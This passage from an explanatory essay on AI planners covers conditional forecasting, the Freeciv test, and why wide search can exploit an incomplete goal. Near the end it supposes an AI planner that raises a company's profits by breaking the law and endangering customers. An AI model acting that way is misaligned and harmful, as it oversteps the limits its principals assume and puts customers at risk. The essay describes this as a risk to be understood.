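A planner has to predict what will happen if it takes an action. About a year before Alexander wrote in November 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI did significantly worse on "if" questions than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander spoke to thought AI had since improved but was still behind the best superforecasters.

To choose well, a planner needs to know what its action would cause, and even a correct answer to an "if" question may not provide that. Suppose a forecaster says that the economy is more likely to be weak in 2027 if the opposition wins the 2026 election. This could be true simply because a weak economy turns voters against the government, in which case the opposition's victory would not harm the economy.

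The institute is testing this kind of forecast with *Freeciv*, a computer strategy game about building a civilisation. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what difference it makes. They can't rerun an election this way, so an AI that does well in the game may do worse in politics.

If AI only matched people at these forecasts, it could still find plans that people miss. Alexander notes that hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, so a human planner can ask them about only a few options. An AI could assess a thousand options at much lower cost. In game-program terms, its judgement would be no better than people's, but its search would be much larger. The larger search would also turn up more of its forecasting errors, making it more likely to choose a plan it had overrated.

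We can't infer a planner's goals from how many options it can find. DeepMind trained AlphaGo to win. If it had trained the program to lose, the same methods could have found unfamiliar ways of losing. Anyone who argues that a strong planner would act against people needs separate reasons to expect it to have harmful goals.

However, a larger search can make an incomplete goal more dangerous. Yudkowsky notes that people expected a strong Go program to build up a visible lead in territory, but AlphaGo often won without one. This did no harm, because winning was all DeepMind wanted. But someone who asks a planner to increase a company's profits also wants it to obey the law and keep customers safe, and may not think to say so because the usual ways of making money are already legal and safe. The planner might find an unfamiliar way that breaks the law and endangers customers.
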